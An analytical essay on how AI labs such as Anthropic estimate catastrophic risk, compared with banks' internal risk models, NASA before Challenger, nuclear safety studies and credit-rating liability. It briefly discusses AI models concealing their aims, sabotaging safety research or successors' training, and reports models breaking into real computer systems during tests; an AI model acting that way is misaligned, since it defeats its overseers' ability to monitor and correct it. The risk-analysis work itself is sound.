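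Anthropic also predicted in 2025 that a highly effective, publicly known method of getting past its biological filters would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In February it checked this prediction and reported that it knew of no such method in more than six months, but that the methods it had found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. Checking estimates like this can build a track record, though Anthropic does the checking itself and can count only the methods it hears about.

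The August report is most specific about new biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gives each group that might try to develop one a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5–20% chance of use per decade. Multiplied together, these give each group a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. He quotes overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is the range for ten such groups.

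The top of that range, a 1 in 50 chance per decade, is about 0.2% a year and 400 times the bottom. Anthropic expects such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19, and its February report cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost $13.8 trillion in lost output. The expected loss is therefore about $276 billion a year at the top of the range and $0.7 billion at the bottom. These figures describe the whole threat, while Anthropic's rating concerns only what its models add to it, but they still show that the word "low" can cover very different levels of risk.

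Mowshowitz thinks even the top figure is too low. He thinks the chance that someone would use a finished weapon or release it by accident is far higher than 5–20%, and he says anyone this uncertain shouldn't trust an estimate as low as 0.2% a year.

Anthropic's February report describes the risk from known weapons in words, though it cites a paper with a numerical estimate. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise nearly sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills. The paper equates this to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Anthropic's text says that AI "could materially increase the likelihood of such events", with a great deal of uncertainty, and readers have to follow the footnote to find the figures.

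### How the August report breaks the risk down

For misalignment, the August report has a more formal structure, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026) describes. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and calculates the risk from each as

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

It then argues for a rating in words for most of the factors.

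| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: Anthropic has reason to think it exists | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, and present in many situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with probability | Low |

This improves on a single word because a critic can say which factor looks wrong. Mowshowitz, for example, disputes the "somewhat low" in the second row. He argues that if a model were misaligned in many situations and nobody had noticed, there would be little reason to expect anyone to have prevented the harm.

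Most of the ratings also depend on the same assumption, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to hide what they are doing, so the company would probably have noticed if something were badly wrong. Suppose the three factors are each estimated at 10%, which gives a product of 0.1%. If the assumption is false and each factor is really 50%, the product is 12.5%, or 125 times as high. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false.

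The total also includes the risk of harm that arises in ways other than the eight Anthropic lists, and the risk of misalignment that somebody causes on purpose. Anthropic rates both as low. A sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts, so, as Mowshowitz points out, a "low" risk of deliberate misalignment rules out "very low" for the total. Yet Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It may have been using "low" more loosely for the parts than for the total, but readers can't check this.

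### From a limit on risk to a duty to explain it

Anthropic published these reports under a policy that it had changed substantially in February 2026. The earlier version committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models at acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic says it dropped that commitment because of competition. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

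Anthropic's policy now recommends measures that would keep catastrophic risk low if the whole industry adopted them, but the company says it can't commit to following all of them alone. It describes its own safety targets as public goals rather than hard commitments. It must also publish Risk Reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

In principle, a duty to explain should make it easier for labs to be candid. The lab in the hospital example had a release limit of 3% and a safety team that believed the risk was 4%. Under this duty, the lab could publish 4% and argue that the model is worth the risk, so the team would have less reason to report 3%.

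The August report is some evidence that this works. Anthropic raised three ratings, corrected an old one and disclosed several embarrassing mistakes in how it had trained its models. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but now says he was wrong, because the company revealed a lot that it didn't have to. But Anthropic also had more bad news to report than in February. It didn't rate any risk above "low" in either report, so the policy hasn't been tested in the hardest case, where the company would have to call a risk high and explain why it was going ahead anyway.

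Mowshowitz also argues against the change. He writes that such policies were originally meant to establish agreement in advance on what a lab would do if a model reached a certain level. He now expects labs to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He says labs should sometimes relax their rules, but the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

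In February, Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a capable group develop such a weapon, and Anthropic said that its models could not. The threshold now covers only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic's August report, its models may give significant help to relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. The new definition may be better, since Mowshowitz considers it reasonable to treat the removal of the need for scarce experts as the main scenario. But a reader who saw "threshold not met" in both reports could miss that the models may have met the February threshold by August.

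The duty to justify the risk is also easy to meet. In February Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business at the frontier lets it do useful things, such as informing the world about AI. The report's summary doesn't quantify the benefits or the risks. In August the company reached the same conclusion while accepting that its models speed up AI development elsewhere. Mowshowitz comments, "They would think that." The old commitment wasn't a firm limit either, since Anthropic itself judged which risks were acceptable, but it at least described a situation in which the company would have to stop.

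### Can the risk be both "low" and 10–25%?

In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. This category is broader than human extinction and includes people misusing AI and conflict between people or nations. In September 2026 the company's alignment science lead put the chance of catastrophe within a decade at above 10%. Both figures look hard to reconcile with a report that rates every risk "low".

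However, a Risk Report covers Anthropic's present models, while the personal estimates cover every developer's AI, including systems that don't exist yet.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year. The total risk over ten years is about 10%, and roughly half of that comes from the final year. The annual risk doesn't pass 1% until the eighth year. Someone who believed this could sincerely call the present risk "very low" and the risk over the decade alarming.

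The estimates are harder to separate when current models affect future risk. Anthropic's misalignment category includes models that sabotage safety research or corrupt the training of their successors. If the chance of an eventual catastrophe is 15%, sabotage that increased it by half would add 7.5 percentage points. If the chance is 1%, the same sabotage would add half a point. An executive who believes the higher figure should therefore worry more about the same chance of sabotage.

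Anthropic may also add to the risk by speeding up AI development. If its work gave the world less time to prepare, and so raised the eventual risk from 15% to 15.5%, that half a percentage point could easily exceed the direct risk from its current models. Anthropic discusses this acceleration separately from the threats it rates, so its "low" ratings could all be correct and still leave out one of the company's largest contributions to the danger.

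The personal estimates and the ratings don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the Risk Reports would get a poor idea of what Anthropic's leaders expect. Mowshowitz would like the reports to forecast the risk from future models and say what the company must do about it. Such forecasts would also let readers check the two kinds of estimate against each other. If Amodei is right and much of the danger comes from models like Anthropic's, the ratings will have to rise well above "low" before the dangerous models arrive.

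### When a lab can't rule out the danger

Labs sometimes have to choose protections for a model before they know how dangerous it is. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic has called this "a precautionary decision".

One of the tests behind the decision was a two-day trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group with only the internet scored 25% on average, while participants who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or about 2.5 times as much. All the plans contained critical failures. The result was below Anthropic's threshold for concern, which was 2.8 times, but not by enough to be reassuring. The 63% had a margin of error of 13 points, and a score of 76% would have been about three times the control group's.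 A less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42%, and Anthropic kept it under the ordinary protections.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can do tasks on a computer. It treated the model as having "High" biological capability, although it said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* matches OpenAI's "High" with the level that concerned Anthropic, at which a model can substantially help people with an undergraduate science background. In February 2026, OpenAI took the same approach to the hacking abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex.

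Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was also slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in OpenAI's policy.

As a precaution, Google DeepMind sets an early-warning level below the level it considers dangerous. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge about weapons of mass destruction to reach the early-warning level. The company added protections while it investigated whether the model had also reached the dangerous level.

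Acting before the evidence is conclusive is often right. Under the Hand formula, protections that cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm from a dangerous model are worth buying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A lab that thinks the chance is between 5% and 60% can act without narrowing that range.

As an estimate, though, "we cannot rule it out" is hedging, because no later event could prove it wrong. It is also useful in court, because a lab can show that it took a precaution without having admitted that it knew the model was dangerous.

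Anthropic's September system card describes the same risk with varying confidence. In the summary, the company judges that Mythos 5.1 can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Later it says that it's difficult to be fully confident, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having this capability. Its discussion of the tests concludes only that the model "may" cross the threshold. The protections are the same in each case, but the first statement would be much more useful to a lawyer trying to prove what Anthropic knew.

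Precaution can also reduce what a lab learns. By February 2026 Anthropic was applying ASL-3 protections to any model about as capable as Opus 4 or better, and saving its expensive human trials for weaker models that might not need those protections. Its report that month assessed Opus 4.6, a more capable model, using the Opus 4 trial. This saves money as long as the protections work, but when they fail, as they did for the contractors, the company needs to know how much help the unprotected model could have given.

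A stronger sign of prudence is whether a lab assumes a model is dangerous when it is unsure, even if doing so is expensive. Anthropic does not do this for automated research, where its policy calls for much more ambitious security. It counts the threshold as met only if it determines that a model has crossed it, and its main evidence that none has is that models don't seem close to replacing its researchers in daily use. It also has some supporting measurements. The strongest model in its August report, which it calls Model 2, solved 62.8% of a set of problems from the company's own work, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would solve at least 85%.

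OpenAI's decision to slow Astra is better evidence of prudence, because delaying a flagship model is costly. Anthropic's change in how it handles the risk of new biological weapons is also better evidence. In February, its filters did not cover all the relevant uses, partly because extending them could hold back beneficial medical and biological research. By September, it was restricting the use of Mythos 5.1 for some of that research, although it had concluded the model was below the threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers, agrees that the model is probably below the threshold but warns that this level of testing is likely to be too shallow for more powerful models.

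## What happens when a low estimate wins approval?

Nobody can yet check whether an AI lab is right to call the risk of a catastrophe "low". Large banks also estimate their own risks and save money when the estimates are low, but borrowers default often enough for researchers to compare the estimates with actual defaults.

### How a lower estimate saves a bank money

A bank funds its loans partly with shareholders' money, called capital, and partly with deposits and other debt. Capital absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay, so regulators require a minimum amount. Banks usually want to hold less, because the capital they free up can support more lending.

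Under the 1988 international rules known as Basel I, banks had to hold capital worth 8% of an ordinary company loan, however safe the company was. This encouraged banks to pick riskier borrowers, who pay more interest. The Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks with approved models base the requirement on their own estimate of a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year.

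*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) shows how much a lower risk estimate reduces the capital a bank needs. When a borrower's estimated probability of default is 0.38%, the median in the paper's data, the bank needs about €5.20 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending. At 0.54%, it needs about €6.10. Requirements rise fastest among the safest borrowers, so small changes in the estimate matter most for them.

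A supervisor had to approve each bank's model. The bank had to have used the model internally for at least three years, and it had to check the model against actual defaults every year.

### What German banks reported

Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each of the 45 banks that adopted the new system had some loans under the old rules and some under the new ones. The banks estimated default probabilities for both kinds, but only the estimates for loans under the new rules affected their capital.

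This gave Behn and colleagues a natural experiment. Some companies had borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had an estimate that affected its capital. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default in the next year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

The researchers also compared the estimates with defaults from 2008 to 2012. For loans under the old rules, the banks were about right or slightly too pessimistic. For loans under the new rules, they were too optimistic every year, in both the recession and the recovery. The table divides about 238,000 yearly records of those loans into four equal groups.

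| Bank's estimate of default | Actual defaults, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100, using the estimate | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The banks did worst on the loans they considered safest. They expected about 6 in 10,000 of those borrowers to default within a year, and 53 did. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of all these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

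The banks may well have known that their estimates were too low. They charged more interest on the loans with lower risk estimates, even when lending to the same company in the same year, which suggests that whoever set the rates had a more realistic view of the risk. But the researchers had to infer the interest rates, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

Some of the bias could also have a more innocent explanation. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model is likely to offer the best terms and win the loan. It then ends up with many borrowers it has overrated, even though nobody deliberately lowered an estimate. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but it fits poorly with the higher interest rates.

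Estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules, so the banks don't seem to have gone back and lowered them. Most of the bias came from loans made after the reform. Staff may have stopped entering unfavourable judgements, such as doubts about a company's managers, into models that the supervisor had already approved. A supervisor could inspect such a model closely and miss the problem, because the model itself hadn't changed.

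### Banks under pressure

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used regulators' data on about 14,900 such loans from 2010 to 2013. They compared each bank's estimate of the borrower's chance of default with the median estimate for the same loan.

Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, and the pattern held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. Estimates from a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by as much as a percentage point, enough to change the capital requirement for a typical loan by a third. The pattern appeared mainly in loans to private companies, where outsiders know less and banks have more room for judgement.

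The estimates from banks with little capital were lower and also did a poorer job of explaining the interest rates on the loans, which suggests that they contained less information. A more optimistic temperament might explain why the estimates were lower, but it wouldn't by itself make them less informative.

Banks can disagree about risk without being biased. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks assigned substantially different risk parameters to the same loans, but only a few were systematically high or low.

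The German and American studies also disagree about where the bias is largest. Behn and colleagues found it among the safest borrowers, where a small change in the estimate frees the most capital. Plosser and Santos found it among riskier borrowers, where a bank must change the estimate more to free the same amount. Both explanations rely on the same formula, so each is less convincing than it would be alone. The link between the bias and a bank's shortage of capital is better evidence because both studies found it.

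A third study found the same link in trading, where banks learn much sooner whether they were wrong. Each bank reports its *value at risk*, which in this study is a loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. In a quarter with 63 trading days, losses should exceed it 0.63 times on average. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarters of data from large banks in the US, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013, and found that they did so 0.54 times on average.

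The average number of breaches was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, so the calibration was worse than it looks. The crisis was only part of the explanation. After allowing for market-wide shocks, a bank whose capital fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter.

Regulators penalise a bank from its fifth breach in a year, with closer supervision and a higher capital requirement that keeps rising until the tenth. Banks just past this threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank already under closer supervision has less to lose from another breach. Worse models at the banks with five breaches could also explain the difference, though it's hard to see why quality would drop so sharply between four breaches and five.

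Because the penalty arrives late, a bank that is short of capital in a crisis can report a low figure now and face the penalty later, when capital is cheaper, or avoid it entirely if markets stay calm. The link between low capital and breaches was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reports were least informative when regulators most needed them.

### Putting a floor under the models

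In *Finalising Basel III* (2017), the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, accepted that banks' own models should be more accurate than its standard formulas, but restricted them because banks have an incentive to minimise the results. It withdrew the most flexible models for loans to large companies and set minimum values for the inputs to the others. It also introduced an *output floor*, which stops a bank's models from bringing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give.

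The minimum default probability for loans to companies is 0.05%. That minimum would have done little to correct the estimates for the safest German loans, which banks estimated would default at an average rate of 0.06% when the actual rate was 0.53%.

The output floor is much stronger. Suppose, for simplicity, that it applied to each loan instead of the bank's total, and that the standard requirement was 8%. Every loan would then need at least €5.80 of capital per €100. The requirement for the safest group in the German table would rise from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults justified. But the third group's requirement would stay at €6.70, which is already above the floor, even though the banks had understated its defaults by a factor of 2.7.

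The floor also penalises banks whose low estimates are accurate. A bank whose borrowers really default only 0.06% of the time would need three times as much capital as the risk justifies. It would have a reason to replace them with riskier borrowers who pay higher interest, which is the problem Basel II set out to solve. But once the floor determines a bank's capital, the bank gains nothing by lowering its estimate further.

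*Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%* gives the Basel Committee's estimate of the final reforms' combined effect on 84 large international banks. The 2.1% is far below the 76% in the German study, but the two figures cover different banks, loans and years.

American regulators want to go further. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes their March 2026 proposal, which would give each bank a single calculation and drop the output floor. Dropping the floor doesn't mean that regulators trust the models again, because the largest banks would lose their models for credit and operational risk entirely, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. These banks could still model trading risk, but only with approval and on trading desks whose models pass regular tests. Hogan Lovells' *Federal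 banking agencies issue long awaited Basel III endgame reproposal* describes the new standard weights as "less tailored than internal models".

*Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the EU now has to decide what to do with its own floor. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) describes one option, which is to make the temporary relief from the floor permanent.

### Could anyone catch an AI lab doing this?

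In the safest German group, the banks' figures implied about 36 defaults, but about 315 happened. If a lab made the same error about a catastrophe, estimating the risk at 0.06% a year when the true risk was 0.53%, there would be a 59% chance that no catastrophe would occur in a century.

However, neither the finding that estimates fell by 22% to 29% nor Plosser and Santos's finding depended on defaults. The researchers only needed several estimates of the same thing from people with different amounts at stake. A regulator could ask a lab, a rival and a disinterested group to estimate the same risks from the same evidence, and check whether the lab's figures are consistently lower. This would take many estimates, since any single gap could be an honest disagreement, and it wouldn't show who was right. The outsiders would also need to be independent of the lab. Researchers studied this problem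 in a trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

The trading evidence applies to the parts of a lab's estimate that people can test often, such as how many attackers get past the safeguards. A good average could hide poor estimates made just before a major launch, so a reviewer should look at pre-launch estimates separately.

A floor would be harder to copy because it has to be based on a standard figure, and nobody has one for AI catastrophes. The Basel Committee faced a milder version of this problem with assets that rarely default, which it said "cannot be modelled reliably or robustly". Requiring certain safeguards whatever the lab's estimate would be the closest AI equivalent to taking away the models. A regulator could also set a minimum for one input. In the hospital example, it might forbid the lab from assuming that fewer than 20% of attackers get past the safeguards unless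 outside testers had measured a lower rate. That rule would burden careful labs too, just as the output floor burdens banks with safe borrowers.

### NASA before the Challenger accident

Banks make thousands of similar loans, while NASA had flown the space shuttle only 24 times when it launched Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. In his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

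In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a main engine failure would cut a flight short. The engineers answered about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it, and that NASA assessed reliability from past experience, quality control and engineering judgement. When Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000.

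Some data supported the higher figures. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and that great care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the shuttle did, they treated its need to be safe as evidence that it was, and argued that its chance of success was necessarily very close to 1.

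They also treated past survival as proof of safety. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. NASA hadn't designed the rings to erode, but tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went about three times as deep as it had on one flight, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Each time a shuttle came back with damaged rings, officials grew more willing to accept the damage, until an O-ring joint failed and destroyed Challenger.

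Twenty-four safe flights were very weak evidence for the managers' risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 over the engineers' 1 in 100. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is almost 100% under the managers' estimate and 79% under the engineers'. The loss of the next flight was much stronger evidence, since all 25 results together were nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, and its later analysis put the risk of the early flights at around 1 in 10.

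Feynman couldn't tell whether the managers had exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding or sincerely believed their number, so the case is weaker evidence of deliberate understatement of risk than the banking studies. It's also famous because it ended in disaster. Other organisations may have had equally overconfident managers but better luck, and nobody has investigated them.

In other respects NASA resembles an AI lab more than a bank does. It had few trials, a possible disaster and a schedule to keep, and its engineers and managers estimated the risk differently. Past survival is even weaker evidence of safety for AI, because labs replace their models every few months, while NASA flew much the same machine each time. Labs can still learn from near misses, as Anthropic did when it raised its rating for misalignment after its models broke into real computer systems during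 tests. NASA instead took the damaged O-rings as evidence of a safety margin.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Unlike the NASA managers' figure, which had hardly any calculation behind it, the US nuclear industry's best-known risk estimate came from a very detailed calculation in the Reactor Safety Study. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, ordered the study in 1972 and chose Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to lead it. Congress then gave the regulatory work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the final report in 1975.

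Rasmussen's team broke accidents into chains of failures and combined their probabilities, much as Murray and colleagues do for AI. It concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. According to the summary, with 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 people or more was about as likely as a meteor strike that did the same, roughly once in a million years.

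The study estimated that its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. The group couldn't say whether the probabilities were too high or too low, because it had found mistakes in both directions.

One of the main difficulties was *common-cause failure*, in which a single event disables several protections at once. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some insulation. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled many of one reactor's emergency systems. If two backup pumps each fail one time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail one time in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables both, the chance of losing both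 pumps is about 100 times higher.

The Lewis group praised the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, but considered the summary a poor description of the full report and open to misuse in the debate over nuclear power. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

Two months later, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so the study's figure implied about a 2% chance of a meltdown by then. One accident can't show that the figure was wrong. The study had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident. Its analysis of what could go wrong was more useful than its overall estimate, and the NRC relied increasingly on such analysis afterward.

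This case depends less than the other two on how often disasters happen, because the Lewis group found the problem by reading the argument. Reviewers can do the same with a lab's estimate. For example, if Anthropic's models can hide what they are doing, several of the company's protections could fail together, as the emergency systems did at Browns Ferry. A reviewer can point this out now, though, like the Lewis group, she may not be able to say what the overall estimate should be.

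Rasmussen's team at least had records of how often pumps and valves failed. Labs have very little data on how often a model conceals its aims, so even a margin of error much wider than a factor of five could be too narrow.

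## What happens when an estimate can bring liability?

The German banks saved capital by underestimating risk. An obvious remedy is to penalize low estimates that turn out to be wrong. Lawmakers and courts have tried this with credit rating agencies, companies that face lawsuits and, in Italy, earthquake scientists. The estimators became more cautious, but much of their caution was aimed at avoiding blame. They issued more warnings, chose vaguer words or stopped writing things down. Some evidence also suggests liability can improve what people disclose.

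### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

A credit rating is an estimate of default risk, given as a grade from AAA for the safest borrowers to D for those in default. Anything below BBB− is "speculative grade", or junk. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave very generous ratings to complex securities built from mortgages and other debt. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) reports that, over two years, the agencies downgraded 90% of the collateralised debt obligations (one type of these securities) that they had rated AAA between 2005 and 2007, and cut 80% to junk.

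Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Until then, agencies had usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions, so investors had to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate. Under the Act, investors can sue if the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to carry out a reasonable investigation. The Act also removed ratings from the safe harbour for forward-looking statements and let the SEC suspend an agency from rating a class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate.

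These penalties apply only to ratings that are too high. Investors may sue the agency if a highly rated company defaults, but they have little to sue over if a company with a junk rating stays solvent. An agency can therefore protect itself either by investigating more carefully or by giving every company a lower rating.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang's *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (2015) compares ratings of US corporate bonds before and after the Act to find out which the agencies did. It covers 26,625 rating announcements from January 2006 to May 2012 and excludes financial companies.

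| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | BB+ | BBB− |
| "False warnings": junk rating, no default within a year | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Average change in bond price after a downgrade | −1.02% | −0.65% |
| Average change in share price after a downgrade | −2.46% | −1.25% |

The first two rows show higher ratings and fewer false warnings, but companies' finances also improved as the recession ended. After Dimitrov and colleagues allowed for profits, debt and other differences between companies, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before it, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high.

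Investors also reacted less to downgrades, as they would if they thought agencies were downgrading companies to protect themselves. Bond prices reacted to upgrades about as much as before.

The change was largest in industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, had little business. The odds of a false warning rose by a factor of about 8 in those industries and 1.35 elsewhere. The researchers argue that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more future profit to lose where Fitch had little business, so they had more reason to protect their reputations.

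"False warning" is a harsh label, though. Suppose an agency gives 100 bonds a grade that means a 2% chance of default within a year, and two of them default. The agency is perfectly calibrated, yet the other 98 ratings count as false warnings. The measure mostly counts junk ratings, so it overlaps heavily with the finding that ratings became stricter. The result held with a two-year limit and with a lower cut-off for junk, but neither change makes the measure a test of calibration.

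No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so the agencies had no missed defaults of that kind to correct, at least among ordinary companies.

### Did the ratings get worse, or only stricter?

Other researchers dispute that the Act made ratings less useful. deHaan compared corporate ratings from 2004 to mid-2007 with ratings during the crisis and from mid-2009 to 2013. He checked whether the lowest-rated companies were the ones that defaulted, how often agencies reversed themselves, and how low ratings were before a default. On these measures, ratings held steady or improved. He also found somewhat lower ratings after the crisis, so the two studies agree that agencies became stricter.

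Lenders nevertheless relied on ratings less. Interest rates on loans followed ratings less closely, and fewer loan contracts tied the rate to the borrower's rating. deHaan attributes this to the failure of mortgage ratings, which he says damaged trust in all ratings, including the good ones. Lenders' use of Fitch, which had played a smaller part in the mortgage losses, fell less than their use of its two larger rivals, which supports his explanation. Loss of trust could also explain why bond prices reacted less to downgrades.

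The choice of which years count as "before" the Act also matters. *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, by Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, covers 1,180 rating events from 2003 to 2014 and divides them into three periods: before the crisis, during it and after the Act. Prices reacted most strongly to downgrades during the crisis. Dimitrov and colleagues include the crisis in their "before" period, so some of the decline they found may only reflect the end of the crisis.

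Downgrades after the Act moved the bond prices of simple companies by 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points more than downgrades in the years before the crisis, depending on how the researchers defined "simple". They found no significant change for complex companies, such as financial firms and businesses with many divisions. They suggest that legal pressure can make it worthwhile to investigate a company that is easy to understand, but may be too weak to do so for one that is hard to understand.

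If AI labs respond in the same way, liability should improve their estimates of how many attackers get past the safeguards more than their estimates of whether a model is hiding its aims, which are much harder to test.

Strict ratings can do harm even when they are accurate enough. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that companies with low ratings, which had the most to lose from another downgrade, cut their borrowing and investment after the Act relative to similar unrated companies.

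### Ratings disappear from the prospectus

The agencies responded much more openly to another part of the Act, which exposed them to Section 11 lawsuits over any rating in a registration statement. Investors don't have to prove intent in these lawsuits. A company could include a rating only if the agency consented to be named as an "expert", and the agencies refused.

Writing as head of the SEC's corporation finance division, Cross (2010) said in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* that the rules for ordinary corporate bonds were different and that the Act shouldn't meaningfully affect the market for them.

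Asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of loans, were a bigger problem. If the sale depended on a rating, SEC rules required the prospectus to disclose it. The issuer needed the rating agency's consent to do so, and could not make a registered sale without it.

Ford's finance company was preparing to sell $1.08 billion of securities backed by car loans. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* describes how four agencies withdrew their ratings from public offering documents and the sale stalled. On July 22, 2010, the day the new liability took effect, SEC staff promised not to recommend action against issuers of these securities for leaving out the ratings, and Ford then went ahead with the sale.

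The promise was for six months. In November the agencies were still refusing, and the SEC staff letter *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) extended the promise "pending further notice".

The Massachusetts Attorney General objected in 2011 that a decision not to enforce a law doesn't change whether companies are breaking it. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC to withdraw its promise not to enforce the law. The promise was still in force when Harrington (2023), a longtime critic of the agencies, complained about it again. He also says, from his own recollection, that an SEC commissioner told a 2015 conference that the SEC had asked Ford to request the 2010 letter.

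The agencies continued to rate these securities, and investors could still find the ratings, but the agencies kept them out of the document that carried the strictest liability. An AI lab could similarly publish a risk estimate on its website and leave it out of its prospectus.

### Estimating the cost of your own lawsuit

A public company being sued has to judge its own chance of losing, in accounts its opponent can read. Under a 1975 rule from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, a loss is "probable" if it is likely, "remote" if the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" if it falls in between.

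If a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, the company must deduct it from profits. If a loss is reasonably possible, the company must disclose an estimate or a range, or state that it can't make one. A company can easily avoid giving a figure by choosing the last option.

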